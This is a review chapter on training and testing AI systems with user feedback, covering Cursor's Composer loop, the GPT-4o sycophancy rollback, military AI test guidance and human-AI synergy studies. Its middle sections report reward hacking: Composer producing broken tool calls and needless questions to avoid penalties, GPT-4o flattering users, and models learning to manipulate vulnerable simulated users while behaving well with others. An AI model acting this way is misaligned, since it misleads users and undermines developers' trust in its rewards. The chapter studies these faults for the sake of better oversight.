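Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the mixed benchmark results for complaints are partly due to the scoring. They asked models to improve criticised answers from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose the one with the fix in only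 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Both of the benchmarks with mixed results are also scored by language models.

One weakness of the reply is that an AI judge also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real chats it agreed only weakly with a human (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in an experiment where the researchers planted the errors. In that experiment, the complaint raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%, which is good evidence that complaints contain useful information. It does not show that training on complaints improves a model, because the experiment only tested revisions to individual answers.

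Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the complaints applied to other people with the same request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person may not want a vegan one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses each user's conversation history to address this, and reports improvements when it measures results user by user. However, its data were fixed in advance, so the model never learned from reactions to the answers it gave after being updated.

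### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor does train on reactions to its latest model. It first did so with Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types and treats each acceptance or rejection as a reward. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an attempt to reproduce the method. (The reproduction used an AI judge in place of programmers, so its good results are not evidence about human feedback.)

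Tab makes one suggestion per request, and the user judges it once. Many training methods instead compare several answers to the same request, which would require users to judge several attempts at the same task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that learning from a single rated attempt can leave better approaches untried. The volume of requests to a live product partly makes up for this.

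Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a project. Jackson and colleagues described the steps of its five-hour training loop in March 2026:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (short pieces of text).
2. The company turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training updates the model's parameters.
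4. The new version goes through regression tests, which check whether it has become worse at known tasks.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

Individual reactions are so noisy that the model needs very large batches of them to make progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change and users previously kept 80 out of 100 edits, they would now keep about 82.

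The test compares programmers using different versions of the model, so it measures a change in what people and the model achieve together. An edit that a programmer keeps is also closer to finished work than a heart under a chat message. But programmers sometimes keep bad code, and the measure leaves out the time they spend checking it. Fewer complaints could mean better code, or users who no longer bother to complain. Shorter waits are welcome but don't make the code more correct. Because Cursor trains on users' responses, an improvement in those responses partly shows that the training met its target. The test also didn't include programmers working without Composer or Composer working alone, so it cannot measure synergy.

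### Two faults in Composer's reward

Composer acts through tool calls, which are commands to do things like open a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Invented rewards show why. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1, and let p be the chance that a proper attempt succeeds. The average reward for trying is

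p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A broken call that Cursor discards gets a reward of 0. Trying a task with a chance p of success gets an average reward of 2p − 1, so breaking the call is better for the model's reward whenever p is below one half. With a 30% chance of success, for example, trying averages −0.4.

When training discards examples with broken tool calls, these calls take up a growing share of the model's outputs on hard tasks. Discarding an example does not directly encourage the behaviour in it, but failures make proper attempts less likely, while nothing makes broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a proper attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

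The other fault was that Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid the risk of a bad edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. With the same invented numbers, a question scores 0, which is again better than the average score for an edit whenever p is below one half. This fault was harder to fix because some requests really are ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure. A smaller penalty of 0.5 per question, for instance, would make asking the better choice only when p is below one quarter. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to keep that rate stable. Without the change, editing would have fallen steeply.

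Users seldom reward a question right away, so whether training encourages a model to ask questions depends on how developers score the missing reaction. Meta trained a model to earn heart reactions and counted a message without one as a negative example, and the model asked too few questions. Cursor's model, Composer, asked too many because its reward did not penalise them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

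On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of being honest or useful to them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

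A new reward can do this without any change to the old one, because training responds to the weighted total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.72. The two answers tie when thumbs make up 30%, and at 40% the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.68. OpenAI's account contains no comparison with a version trained without thumbs, so their contribution in the real case is unknown.

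Before the release, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for and no test in the release process measured. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These were much the same reactions that the new reward relied on, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

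By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

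### Do real users expose a bad reward?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a live product gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that these exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, they say, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. Cursor did encounter unexpected reward hacking in simulated tasks when it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for Composer 2.

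As Jackson and colleagues state, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Meta's version 12 supports Jackson and colleagues, since the live test showed that real users' activity fell while its reward-model scores rose. With GPT-4o, users' reactions were a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them, so a live test that counted those reactions favoured the faulty model. Wider use exposed the fault within days, but only after the update had reached everyone, and by then OpenAI was looking at more than the ratings. Even at Cursor, engineers caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate.

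An A/B test that reports one average for all users could also easily miss harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

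Cursor's argument is strongest for coding, where programmers can run the code and see whether it works. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't see the result. Small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a separate judge had accepted. In an online shopping task, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. One judge read the user's reactions and mistakenly counted polite thanks as success. Three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. A better judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes. They then declined slowly because there were too few clear verdicts to train on.

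In another task, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database where the model did the work. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed, and the customers had thanked the model for them. Reading reactions more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the customers did not know that the work had failed. The models were very small and the customers were simulated, so the figure may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

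## How users' feedback is built into testing and fielding

When a company learns from live users, as Cursor does by releasing a new model every few hours, those users are the first to encounter any faults. This is tolerable when the fault is minor, such as a coding assistant asking a needless question. Where a fault could kill people, organisations also collect feedback in trials before release. Each time the system changes, they then have to decide how much of the evidence from those trials still applies.

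The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has published an unusually detailed procedure for building users' feedback into testing and fielding. The procedure is easier to follow with an invented example, in which an army is buying software that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video. An analyst confirms or rejects each box, and a commander acts on the confirmed ones.

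### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system. They run the software on recorded footage, count how many vehicles it finds and how often it mistakes a shed for a vehicle, and check whether it keeps up with the video. The results go back to the designers.

In operational testing, the intended users work with the system under realistic mission conditions. For example, a unit might use the software on a night exercise, with radio traffic and a tired analyst, while testers check whether the unit finds the vehicles it needs to. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising test measures as ideas about the mission develop, because technical scores may not reflect performance in the field.

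The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems and provides for four datasets. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. Developers never see the fourth, which has no examples in common with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions.

The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning because the Department considers its test procedures for them immature. It therefore does not apply to a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

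Retraining makes it harder to separate developmental from operational tests, because users may try a different version from the one engineers measured. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) therefore calls for evaluations that also apply to untested versions.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that the software makes a dangerous mistake on no more than one flight in 10,000. They need about 30,000 flights without such a mistake, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. If developers retrain the model every month, testers strictly speaking have to restart the count each time.

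The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives an example of a vehicle that keeps learning while in use. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it starts to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could affect how the vehicle crosses any brown terrain, and earlier test results no longer describe the current vehicle.

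The Department of Defense expects that future autonomous systems will need continuous evaluation instead of separate developmental and operational phases. After accepting a system, testers would keep analysing its logs and users' comments, run it through realistic scenarios, and use "red teams" to try to make it fail. This costs money long after a purchase would normally be complete. In its February guidebook, the department notes that programmes have to keep test teams and equipment they would usually cut back after fielding.

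### What testers need to learn from users

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published a framework in 2024 for testing human systems integration, the fit between a system and the people who work with it. The framework arranges 13 concepts according to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. The table gives the Department of Defense's summaries of seven of them, with illustrations from the invented drone system.

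| Concept | What testers do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Check how well users can predict what the system will do | Show analysts new footage and ask which vehicles the software will miss |
| Boundary awareness | Check whether users know the system's limits | Ask what happens in fog |
| Trust and reliance | Compare how much users rely on the system with how well it performs | See whether analysts check more boxes at dusk, when the software is worse |
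| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits | Add a second video feed |
| Emergence | Pay for unscripted exercises and investigate any surprising behaviour | Let the opposing side hide its vehicles however it likes |
| Function allocation | Have the programme submit its division of work for evaluation | State who decides where the camera points |
| Training quality | Judge the training by its effect on typical users | Train ordinary analysts, then test them |

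CDAO recommends putting systems in front of operational users early and often, starting with mock-ups of the interface, where changes such as moving a button take little work. Users can also reveal at this stage that the designers have chosen the wrong task. For example, the designers may be planning a system to find vehicles when analysts already do that easily but struggle to follow a vehicle behind trees.

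The framework combines behavioural tests with surveys and interviews because each can mislead without the others. For example, an analyst may report checking every box while the logs record confirmations half a second apart. The logs show that the checking is superficial, but not why. In an interview, the analyst might explain that the boxes disappear too quickly to check.

The choice of test users matters just as much. CDAO wants testers to assess training with representative users, not with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, who have exceptional skill or practice. For example, if the software finds 70 of 100 vehicles by itself, a golden crew that spots 80% of the missed ones brings the total to 94, while an ordinary crew that spots 40% brings it to 82. An army that tested only the golden crew would expect 12 more vehicles per hundred than its ordinary units would find.

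Unscripted exercises, known as free play, can expose situations that the designers of a scripted test did not think of. The analysts, the software and the opposing side all respond to each other, and can behave in ways that none of them would alone. No two runs are the same, which makes it difficult to compare versions, but testers can turn each surprise into a scripted case and run it again on later versions.

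CDAO also wants tests of both the AI and its users to continue after fielding, partly because people often become less engaged in their work as an AI takes over tasks. However, CDAO acknowledges that there are no ready-made measures for emergence or for the effect of an AI's explanations, and that some of the surveys it wants do not exist yet.

Testing practice has changed more slowly than the guidance. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (September 2025), Singh and Szajnfarber argued that testing had concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators. Part of the problem is who has the authority to require changes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends that the Air Force appoint a general or senior executive to lead AI testing, with the power to make changes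 and extensive experience of human systems integration. An earlier committee's proposals for an incident repository and user tests before each update would need such a leader to fund and enforce them.

### Testing the team

The two 2025 guidebooks go further into how people and machines work together but cover different products. The September guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically and excludes decision aids, so it would apply to a drone that flies itself but not to the software that marks the drone's video.

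In February, the Department of Defense proposed examining whether team members understand the situation in compatible ways, how they hand tasks to each other, and whether each has the resources to do its part. Its example is a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. They may share the whole area or split it, and the split may be fixed or shift during the mission. If it shifts, somebody has to decide when. Even if both search well, they can miss part of the area if each leaves it to the other, and scoring them separately would not reveal the gap.

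The Department also warns against judging teams by results alone, because tests cover too few situations and a team can reach a good result for a bad reason. For example, software that finds tanks by their tracks in the mud will score well until the ground dries. Testers therefore need instruments that record what information the machine used and what the team paid attention to. Measures of stress and workload are well established, but measures of the interaction itself are still being researched.

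The September guidebook matches the test to the person's role:

- If a person approves each action, testers concentrate on whether the interface presents the recommendation well enough for an informed decision.
- If a person supervises and can step in, testers check whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person can respond effectively.
- If nobody is involved during the task, testers check whether the system acts reliably within its orders.

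Control passes between people and machines at the moments when misunderstandings are most dangerous. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to examine an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its test flights. In this method, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

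The team had already completed the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the analysis found 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make one of them safe was potentially unsafe. Nobody knows how many of the issues would have led to an accident, but the case shows that standard reviews can miss faults in human-machine handovers that a more systematic method finds on paper.

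### What still applied in 2026

The US military must follow instructions and manuals, while guidebooks and frameworks are only advisory. The operational testing manual falls under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoDI 5000.98. A newer instruction from the Department of War still requires tests under DoDI 5000.98 and under DoDI 5000.89, the general instruction on testing. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in effect since 25 February, also takes its authority from DoDI 5000.89. This is indirect but good evidence that the 2024 rules remained in force after the department was renamed.

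The advisory documents were also still in circulation. The February 2025 guidebook is listed in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* that the Defense Acquisition University keeps for people who buy military equipment, and CDAO still linked to its human systems framework in July 2026. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) refocused CDAO on accelerating military AI, starting with seven projects that year. Faster delivery could involve users sooner, or it could displace the slower trials that the framework calls for. Oakley (2026) concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the Pentagon needed to update its test policies to support its modernisation efforts.

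### The route of one field report

Taken together, the requirements in these documents show how a complaint would be handled from start to finish, although no single document follows one all the way through. Suppose the drone software is in use and an analyst notices a box labelled "armoured vehicle" around a tractor.

The error report needs the version of the model, the video frames, the label and confidence score that the software displayed, what the analyst did, and what the object turned out to be. Engineers need the version so that they don't look for the fault in a model that no longer has it, and they need the frames to reproduce the fault. The analyst's action shows whether the error spread beyond the software, and the object's confirmed identity shows whether the software was wrong. Software can record the first few items automatically, but the object's identity may be confirmed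 only days later, in another unit's files.

Somebody then sorts the reports, merging duplicates, putting urgent cases first and checking whether the system was at fault. This person needs to know the users' job as well as the software, because an engineer who knows only the software may also fail to recognise a tractor under a tarpaulin.

The next step is to decide what to change. If the software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in all conditions, developers can retrain the model with more examples of tractors. If it already gives these detections a low confidence score that analysts overlook, a clearer display may be enough. If the display is clear but analysts misunderstand the score, they need training. If the confusion occurs only at dusk and nobody can fix it soon, commanders can forbid using the software then. Retraining is often the most disruptive of these options because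 it can alter the software's behaviour on every other kind of vehicle.

The change also determines which earlier test results remain useful:

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Old scores, as a baseline only | Unassisted and joint performance |
| New display | Unassisted performance, if the model and its inputs are the same | Joint performance and workload |
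| New user training | Unassisted performance | Joint performance and users' mental models |
| Ban on use at dusk | Results from daylight | Whether users keep to the limit |
| New camera or processor | Results for parts that the change does not affect | Unassisted performance on the new equipment, then joint performance |

The last row is easy to overlook because the model itself has not changed. But the Department of Defense notes that a dirty lens or new hardware can make an AI component less effective, and it requires testers to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit another platform. A retrained model also needs regression tests, in case it has learned to recognise tractors but become worse at recognising trucks.

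The February guidebook recommends releasing a system in phases, for example to selected users first, and agreeing in advance on performance thresholds that trigger action. Users then need to hear what has changed. Otherwise, an analyst who has learned to reject every box around a tractor will keep doing so after the fault is fixed, and will reject correct boxes.

Reports can get lost anywhere along this route. As an invented example, suppose the software makes 1,000 errors. Analysts notice 30% of them and report 20% of those, and half of the reports contain enough information to reproduce the fault. That leaves 30 usable reports. A simpler report button might double that number even if the software made just as many errors.

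Feedback can also be lost because of contracts. The Department of Defense warns that companies may refuse to share important data with government testers because it is proprietary. The army then has a complaint but lacks the supplier's evidence needed to investigate it. The Department's remedy is to write access to data into the contract before signing. Feedback is also lost when users never hear what became of their reports and stop sending them.

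### A training system for emergency call-takers

The emergency communications centre in Nashville, Tennessee, followed much of this route. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe a system in which language models play distressed callers over the phone and then assess how well trainees followed the rules. The system has no access to live emergency calls. Within six months it grew from a pilot on 18 workstations to 190 users and 1,120 training sessions.

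The first useful feedback came from people trying an early version. The centre's staff had asked for "more realistic training scenarios" but struggled to explain what they meant, and the researchers assumed that they needed more types of emergency. After a month, the team delivered a minimal working system, and trainers who used it realised that the variety of callers mattered more. A heart attack reported by a calm native speaker requires different skills from one reported by someone panicking in a second language. Trainers began to bring in clips of real calls and point to the moments they wanted the system to imitate.

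Once the system was in use, trainees could report errors at any time. Each report went first to quality assurance staff, along with the recording, the activity log and the system's reasons for its assessment. The staff compared these with the centre's standards, and critical faults then went into weekly rounds of development.

This check mattered because 28.24% of the error reports blamed the system for trainees' own mistakes. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address but had not confirmed the spelling or the cross-streets, which the rules require. If the developers had changed the system to give credit in this case, it would have accepted a dangerous shortcut.

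Chen and Ma attribute these mistaken reports to stress. They found that their share rose by 2.6 percentage points for each unit on a scale of scenario complexity. But trainees' performance also fell by 6.7 points per unit, so they had more lost marks to dispute. Stress is plausible, but the data cannot show whether the cause was stress or misunderstanding of the rules. The percentage also depends on the judgment of the centre's own staff, and there is no figure for how often two reviewers would have agreed.

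Most of the reports did not fall into this group, so it would also be wrong to dismiss trainees' complaints. Trainees also reasonably objected to the tone of the assessments, which at first mainly listed what they had missed. The team added what trainees had done well. Among users who faced highly complex scenarios, the share of sessions completed rose from 76% to 89%. The system was changing in other ways too, so this before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the rise. Completing a session also doesn't show that the user learned from it.

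The best measurements are of the automatic assessor. The team and the centre's experts translated 1,651 rules into formal logic, so the language model only had to answer narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address within the first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, this approach agreed with experts 94.3–95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that relied on a language model alone. The gain is in the system's own accuracy, and it comes from a design that experts could read and correct.

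Preparing a new call-taker can require up to 720 hours of one-on-one instruction. Chen and Ma do not measure how many of those hours the system saved or whether its trainees handle real calls better, although these are the benefits that matter most to the public. One training coordinator initially doubted that an AI could imitate distress but later championed the system, which is evidence that staff accepted it and that the simulated callers sounded convincing.

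### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, resembles the invented example more closely. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers tried the software in a series of live exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and engineers working alongside them revised it in response to their feedback. Changes therefore came soon after complaints, and the complaints came from the people who would have to rely on the software.

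With the software, about 20 people could reportedly match the output of a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 in the Iraq war. But this compares exercises with a war fought two decades earlier with different sensors and networks, so it cannot isolate the contribution of the AI, let alone that of the soldiers' feedback. It also doesn't measure accuracy, and a team that works faster can make more mistakes in the same time.

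### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires parts of this procedure for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in dispatching emergency services, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

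After sale, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

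The Act also requires a new assessment of whether a system complies with the law after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A provider that wants to keep learning from its users therefore has an incentive to decide before release what their feedback will be allowed to change.

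## Whether feedback to people improves the joint result

Most of the feedback described so far changes the AI. People can also get better at working with an AI that stays the same if they learn how often it is right, which cases it fails on, and how well they do on those cases themselves.

Suppose the analyst who checks the drone software has to decide whether each marked object is a vehicle. Half the video was shot in daylight and half at dusk. The software is right 95% of the time in daylight and 55% of the time at dusk, while the analyst is right 75% of the time in both, so each is right 75% of the time overall. An analyst who knows only these overall figures has no reason to prefer the software's answer or their own. An analyst who knows that the software does worse at dusk can follow it in daylight and ignore it at dusk, and the pair then reaches 85% accuracy. But if the analyst is right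 only 50% of the time at dusk, ignoring the software there lowers the pair's accuracy to 72.5%, below the 75% the software reaches alone.

People who lack this knowledge can easily make results worse by overriding an AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, in which an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. Overriding at random would reject three correct recommendations for every wrong one, so participants did only a little better than chance. Presenting the advice differently changed how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

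### Learning from results

Outcome feedback lets the analyst keep a rough count of who was right and in what conditions, but even perfect feedback takes time to work. An AI that is right 75% of the time will usually score between 60% and 90% on 30 cases. If 15 of those cases come from dusk, when its true accuracy is 55%, it could easily score anything from 30% to 80% on them. After 30 results, the analyst can therefore judge the software's overall accuracy fairly well, but still has a poor idea of where it fails.

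Errors in feedback make it much slower to learn how reliable the software is. Suppose one in five reports of an object's true identity is wrong. Software that is right 90% of the time then appears to be right 74% of the time, and software that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 62% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so telling the two apart takes about four times as many cases. If feedback is delayed, the analyst may have forgotten their own judgment and the software's by the time it arrives, and the developers may have replaced the model.

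Much of the advice people ask chatbots for has late or unclear results, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Financial advice may take years to prove right or wrong, a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and some questions about history or politics never get a final answer. Berger and colleagues add that people also need to see the features that separate cases the AI handles well from cases it handles badly. For example, an analyst who can't tell when a video was shot will not learn to distrust the software on footage shot at dusk, however many results they see.

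### The average result

The usual starting point for the evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026.

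On average, human-AI teams performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. This difference, called synergy, had a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), equivalent to scoring 2.3 points lower on a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64.

Results varied widely around this average. Synergy was 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) where people were better than the AI, and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) where the AI was better. In two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, 4 points below the AI's own score. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%. If the errors of people and the AI were independent,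 a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, which is 19 and 5 points above the actual results.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible but untested. Another factor is that a stronger AI leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so those who were bad at judging when to trust the AI could overrule it even when it was better at the task.

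A stronger AI doesn't always lead to negative synergy. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right and the best AI on each team got about three quarters, yet the teams scored 81.7%. Each team had two AI answers, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both, so people mostly chose between the AI answers rather than supplying their own. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing people where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject, instead of giving them a single accuracy figure at the start.

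In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people how an AI reached its answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to synergy. Researchers had put a lot of effort into both, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving them less attention.

### Studies with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 studies and drew a different lesson, that participants seldom had much chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Outcome feedback was also rare in an earlier survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, appearing in only 6.

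The table shows the estimates of synergy from the re-analysis, published in final form in September 2026. Each range is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
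| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both intervals for conditions with feedback include zero, so these studies do not establish that teams with feedback beat the better of the human or the AI alone. The intervals are also wide. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the one in the last row runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 4.8.

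The evidence that feedback is associated with higher synergy is somewhat better, at least when the AI gives explanations. Berger and colleagues assessed this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across all the studies, the data are 2.36 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none, which is weak evidence for a difference. Among conditions with explanations, the Bayes factor is 21, which is strong evidence, and the estimated difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor is 0.59, which slightly favours no difference.

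A possible reason is that an explanation can make wrong advice as convincing as right advice. If people see whether the advice was right, they can learn which explanations tend to come with correct answers. Without that feedback, they may just be persuaded more often.

None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks where feedback is easy to learn from. Berger and colleagues added the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded to their analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. This makes it less likely that those characteristics explain the result, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The strongest result also depends on very few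 studies. Only four of the ten studies with feedback had conditions with explanations, according to the supplement to the re-analysis.

The estimates could also be too low, because most studies averaged over all cases, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues could follow individual answers over time in three studies. In these, participants moved towards the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

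### Experiments that vary feedback

Randomised experiments on feedback exist outside this collection. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. The participants saw each person's age and race, the couple's ratings of each other and how similar their interests were. They gave a probability for each of 12 couples, then went through the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate. The researchers randomly decided who would see the actual outcome after each second prediction, and who would see a bar chart explaining the AI's reasoning. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people, and counted only the predictions for the last ten couples.

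They measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves halfway, to 60%, has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Feedback raised trust by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. It reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 and 0.05 standard deviations, and the second reduction could easily be due to chance. Trusting the AI more should have helped, because it was better than the participants on average, but feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3%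 to 7%.

Many of these reactions seem to follow a single bad experience. When the AI's advice had made someone's prediction worse, that person trusted it less on the next couple and made a larger error. Only people who saw the outcomes showed this pattern. An AI with 79% accuracy is wrong for roughly one couple in five, so one failure is weak evidence against it. Ahn and colleagues found the pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs confirmation.

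Explanations had no reliable effect on trust or errors, and feedback worked no better with them than without. This fits poorly with the re-analysis by Berger's team, in which feedback helped mainly alongside explanations. It doesn't refute that finding, since ten couples may be too few for people to learn when a bar chart is a good guide, and other kinds of explanation may work better. But participants here were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, so differences between studies cannot explain the result.

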